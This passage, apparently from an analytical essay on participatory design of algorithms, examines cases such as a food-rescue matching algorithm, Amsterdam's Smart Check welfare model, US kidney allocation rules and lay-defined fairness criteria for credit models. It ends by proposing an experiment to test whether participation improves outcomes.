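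2. Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand, for example by giving more points to organizations in poorer areas.
3. These 15 compared their two models without knowing which was which, and picked the one that better represented their views. Ten picked the model that the software had learned, and five picked their own rules.

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the organizations that could take it, and the ranking counts as its owner's vote. Under the Borda rule, the organization in position *k* out of *m* gets *m* − *k* points from each ranking. A dispatcher sees the 12 organizations with the most points and makes the final choice.

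Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. Averaging their suggestions gave 46% of the votes to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were only three employees, each had about 15 votes out of 100, while each person from a recipient organization had three.

Suppose the employees rank three organizations A, B, C, the recipients and volunteers rank them C, B, A, and the donors rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda rule, A gets 92 points, B 111 and C 97. B wins although only the donors, with 11% of the votes, put it first. The rule often favours compromises like this, and participants noticed that the 12 recommendations often didn't include any group's first choice.

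The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so food pantry staff spoke for them. The participants were volunteers who had answered an email. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire had a university degree.

### Whether the votes made the difference

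The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organizations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
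| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and did not make the trips longer. The simulation excluded organizations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but in practice some of the others would probably have turned donations down.

The comparison also can't show what participation contributed, because it compared the participants' algorithm with busy dispatchers, not with an algorithm designed by experts alone. Choosing at random among the available organizations gave a Gini index of 32, a more equal distribution than the participants' algorithm produced. Much of the improvement in equality may therefore come from using any software that considers every organization, including those a dispatcher would forget. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) built another matching algorithm from the same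 charity's records, apparently without a vote of this kind, and report that it also made the distribution much fairer. Testing both algorithms on the same donations would better show what the votes added.

The shift towards poorer areas is more likely to reflect the participants' wishes, since a random choice would not favour those areas. But all the participants wanted to prioritize organizations in greater need, so an expert who had asked a few of them might have chosen similar weights.

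In interviews, every participant said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, in some cases because they had found the choices hard to make themselves. However, the interviewers had also built the algorithm, and one donor said he thought it was fair because he had come to trust them. There was no comparison group, and 8 of the 23 participants had dropped out before the final sessions. The interviews also don't show what outsiders would think. In Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, information about who had developed an algorithm had no clear effect on its average fairness rating.

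One volunteer who took part trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food. The employees discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour large organizations, and one found that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. Correcting that belief is probably the study's best evidence that participation can improve decisions, because the mistake could have affected where the food went.

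Food Rescue Hero, the charity's software platform, later introduced a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. According to the platform's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool began with research by Lee and a colleague. It removes organizations that can't take a donation, then ranks the others higher if they are near the donor or haven't received food for a while. It doesn't use data on food insecurity, because these are missing for some areas. The description doesn't mention poverty or the participants' voting models.

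Distance and time since the last donation were the two factors the charity's own employees had weighted most heavily. The other groups had given similar weight to poverty, income and access to food. So the deployed tool seems closer to what the employees wanted than to what everyone decided together. It may still be an improvement. The lead dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue says it helps her team reach underserved organizations, but Food Rescue Hero gives no figures for who now gets the food.

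### Amsterdam consults its welfare recipients

Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam developed to screen welfare applications, closely resembles the imaginary city's system. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 for further investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did. It also had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved an algorithm.

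The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The Council could advise but had no power to decide. In late 2021 the developers presented the model, its data and their analysis of bias, and answered questions. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections. The Council thought that treating year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

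In response, the developers used fewer features and removed some that could introduce bias, including age, but carried on with the project. The city's data protection officer, a commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. This counts against Himmelreich's argument that elected representatives make direct participation redundant, since the representatives here had no say until the system was ready to use.

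### Bias before and after the correction

To test the model for bias, officials had to choose a fairness measure. They chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculates this and three other measures for the first version of the model:

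| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city had rejected the fourth measure because it thought the measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to harm to vulnerable groups. That argument is reasonable, but Wong thinks affected people should discuss choices like this, and officials made this one.

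The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although nationality was not among its features. The developers tried to correct this by reweighting past cases in training. Among applicants whose applications had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the opposite for applicants whose applications had been fine. In tests on earlier applications, the new model almost eliminated this gap but widened the one between full-time parents and other applicants.

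The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project.

Some of this reversal could be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. But the city could not rule out discrimination either, which is why the alderman stopped.

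The sources disagree about how well the model worked. openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, with little change in how often they found a problem. The disagreement is hard to resolve. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two. The journalists also had to rely on totals the city calculated for them, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

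The system's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives a more favourable picture. Last updated in September 2025, it lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better at choosing whom to investigate. The city wrote those claims before it had the pilot's results and has not corrected them, which limits the entry's usefulness to the public.

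### What the Council's advice achieved

The Council influenced which features the model used. Whether this made the model fairer is unknown, because neither the city's record nor the investigation compares versions with and without the features the developers removed. Removing age may have satisfied a moral objection without changing the results much.

It is less clear that the Council helped to end the project. openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial and notes that the city council later had similar concerns. But the alderman stopped the project 20 months after the Council's advice, once the pilot had failed to rule out discrimination. A few weeks earlier, Hans de Zwart, a researcher the city had asked for expert advice, had also recommended stopping it. The pilot's results might well have led to the same decision without the Council.

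Following the Council's advice in 2022 would have saved the city part of the roughly €535,000 it estimates it spent, and spared applicants the wrongful investigations the pilot caused. But caseworkers would have gone on screening applications, and the city had found in its own analysis that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Council, agrees that the old process was discriminatory, and the city returned to it when it abandoned Smart Check. Stopping may still have been right, for example because of the privacy objection, but it didn't give the city a fairer way to decide whom to investigate.

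The case counts against the suspicion that participation works mainly by winning people over. The Council's members heard detailed presentations, saw the developers act on some of their criticisms, and still opposed the system. The pilot's manager, quoted by the Pulitzer Center, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. But the members also had specific objections, and the pilot gave some support to their worry about discrimination.

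Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that don't keep up with prices and the constant need to document changes in circumstances. A consultation about an algorithm gives people little chance to say so. *Just public algorithms* (Pallett, Price and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in its mapping of 77 cases of public engagement with algorithms in UK public services between 2013 and 2020. The cases varied in topic, participants and methods, and many participants expected benefits, but the algorithmic approach sometimes closed off other ways of providing a service.

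### Ten years of argument about kidneys

In the US, a national transplant network sets the rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the network's effort to replace its old rules, which took about ten years and ended with a new algorithm in December 2014. Patients, donors' families, doctors and others could comment on proposals and speak at public meetings. The network also published simulations of the proposals' effects. The network's board, whose members were mostly medical professionals, made the final decision under federal supervision.

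An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many years of life a kidney transplant would add. It was expected to add the most years in total, but it would have given fewer kidneys to older patients and more to younger ones, and many people thought this unfair. A later plan to match the ages of donors and recipients raised problems under federal rules against age discrimination. Under the final rules, the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest with them, and waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest.

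The new rules also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joined the list later. This helps patients whose doctors were slow to refer them, and those patients are disproportionately Black. After the change, the gap in transplant rates between Black and white patients narrowed. The rules changed for the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group to show whether they caused the improvement. The professionals could also have changed how they counted waiting time without ten years of public debate.

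The debate had a clearer effect on the first proposal. Without objections from patients and others, the network might have adopted a rule that put much more weight on extra years of life. Whether dropping that rule made the outcome fairer depends on which theory of fairness is right. Someone who judges the system by total years of life would say public involvement made it worse.

The public debate also did not fix a serious problem. Laboratories used a formula that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients, which made them look healthier and could delay the date from which their waiting time counted. The network banned this formula for kidney allocation in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black patients affected and credit them with the lost time. People had argued about the allocation rules for ten years, but the formula was in the medical tests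 that supplied the data, not in those rules. Participants who discuss only a system's visible rules can easily miss such a fault, as could claimants who discuss a city's features without asking how officials recorded them.

In 2021 the network also replaced its fixed regional boundaries with a rule based on distance from the donor's hospital. These later changes support Wong's condition that people should be able to reopen a decision, because even a long and fairly open process did not get everything right.

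### How often affected people have real influence

Projects that give affected people some influence exist in many countries. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 of them. People most often helped define the problem (85 projects), govern the system (72) or evaluate it (57). They helped train a model in only 16 projects and develop one in 9.

Having so few people help with training isn't necessarily bad, because someone who decides whether a city needs a fraud model has more power than someone who labels cases for it. But the map shows only the stages at which people took part, and those who helped define the problem may not have been able to reject the project.

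The map also can't show how common real influence is, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to affect decisions. He found them mainly through English and German websites, and more than half are in the US, the UK, Canada or Kenya. The map does not measure the quality of participation or whether the systems became fairer.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations with a survey of 130 people who develop AI commercially. Of the 29 organizations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders in order to share decision-making power, but only 11% of the developers gave a reason like this for involving them. Far more wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

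The developers mostly involved users and experts. While 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public. Welfare applicants are usually affected by a system they don't use, because the official is the user.

The timing also limited what participants could change. Developers mostly asked outsiders to test prototypes or try the interface, after someone else had decided what the system was for. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten developers, and none had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it affected. One developer described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

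Most of the survey participants came from an online research panel, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about the subject and seemed to care about it more than most, which makes it more striking that none of them had shared this decision. If the survey is roughly right, we can't learn much from most commercial participation about what happens when affected people have power, because they rarely have any.

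### When lay people set the fairness criteria

Giving affected people more power would change systems only if they wanted something different from what experts choose. Two experiments suggest they do. In both, people without AI training assessed a model that predicts credit risk from the German credit data.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose the features by which the model should not discriminate, a fairness measure for each, and the largest gap they would accept. Experts who use these data usually check age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. The 26 participants in the main analysis chose an average of six features each, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. Fifteen wanted to check for discrimination based on whether someone had given a telephone number.

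The participants also used different measures for different features. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same when only one feature of the person changes. In 28 of the 128 cases, none of the eight measures on offer was what they wanted, so they described their own. Overall, they would accept smaller gaps than experts usually allow. Ten people reordered their priorities during the session, so a quick survey might not have captured their considered views.

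Because the study was about outcomes, the researchers had left out four other people who judged the model by whether it used the right information to assess someone's ability to repay. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave people a way to express such views. Eighteen participants produced 47 fairness criteria. Of these, 18 concerned the process, and 12 participants wrote at least one of them. One participant, for example, wanted savings and credit history to count, with credit history given the most weight, and age and gender to be ignored.

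All these process criteria were about features, which fits the view that a fair process uses only acceptable information. But the software steered people towards such criteria. Apart from an option to give every applicant the same checks, its ready-made process rules were about whether and how much each feature counted. Someone who cared most about getting a hearing had no obvious place to say so. The experiment therefore shows that many people want some control over the process, but not which parts they care about most.

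With so many criteria, some would conflict with others, as the usual fairness measures do, and some would be hard to test. In the German data, the smaller of the two groups defined by foreign-worker status has only 37 of the 1,000 people. A random test set of 200 people would include about seven of them, so a single different decision can move the group's result by about 14 percentage points. If people set strict limits for many small groups, even a model that treated everyone alike would often fail by chance.

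Both experiments were small, and no real loans depended on them. The researchers didn't train new models to meet the participants' criteria and then see who gained or lost. So the experiments are fairly good evidence that affected people would ask for different systems, but they don't show whether those systems would treat people better.

### Building the same system with and without participation

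No one in these cases built the same system both with and without participation. Researchers could do this for a benefits office without putting any applicants at risk. They would have experienced investigators thoroughly check about 2,000 past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. They would keep the results secret and use them to test both versions.

The researchers would then recruit 80 development teams and give them all the same older records, deadline and budget. Half the teams, chosen at random, would spend part of their budget on a panel of eight claimants. The researchers would select the claimants by lot and pay them, and each panel would have binding votes on the features, the fairness measure, the threshold and whether to use a model at all. The other teams would spend the same amount on whatever they thought would help most, such as interviews with caseworkers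 or better records, so that extra money couldn't explain any better results from the teams with panels.

If a panel decided against any model, the test would use decisions by the office's caseworkers on the same applications. As Amsterdam found, rejecting a model does not remove bias from the existing process.

The researchers would count the eligible families each system wrongly flagged, overall and in the group with the highest rate, and the ineligible claims it missed. Before the teams started, a separate group of claimants and taxpayers would decide how much each kind of mistake should count, so that a team couldn't win just by flagging almost nobody. With 40 teams on each side, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points in wrongful flags, if the rate typically varied by about 4 points between teams.

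To measure acceptance separately, the researchers would describe the systems and their results to claimants who had not been on any panel, and ask them to rate the systems. They would tell only half of these claimants when a panel had helped build a system. If knowing about the panel raised ratings, but the systems with panels did no better in the test, participation would have made the systems easier to accept without making their outcomes fairer. If the systems with panels did better in the test, the knowledge and choices of affected people would have improved outcomes more than the other uses of the money did.

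If a system got equal test results with and without panels, an instrumentalist would have no reason to pay for them. This would not refute Wielinga and Buijsman's argument about domination, which doesn't depend on panels improving results.
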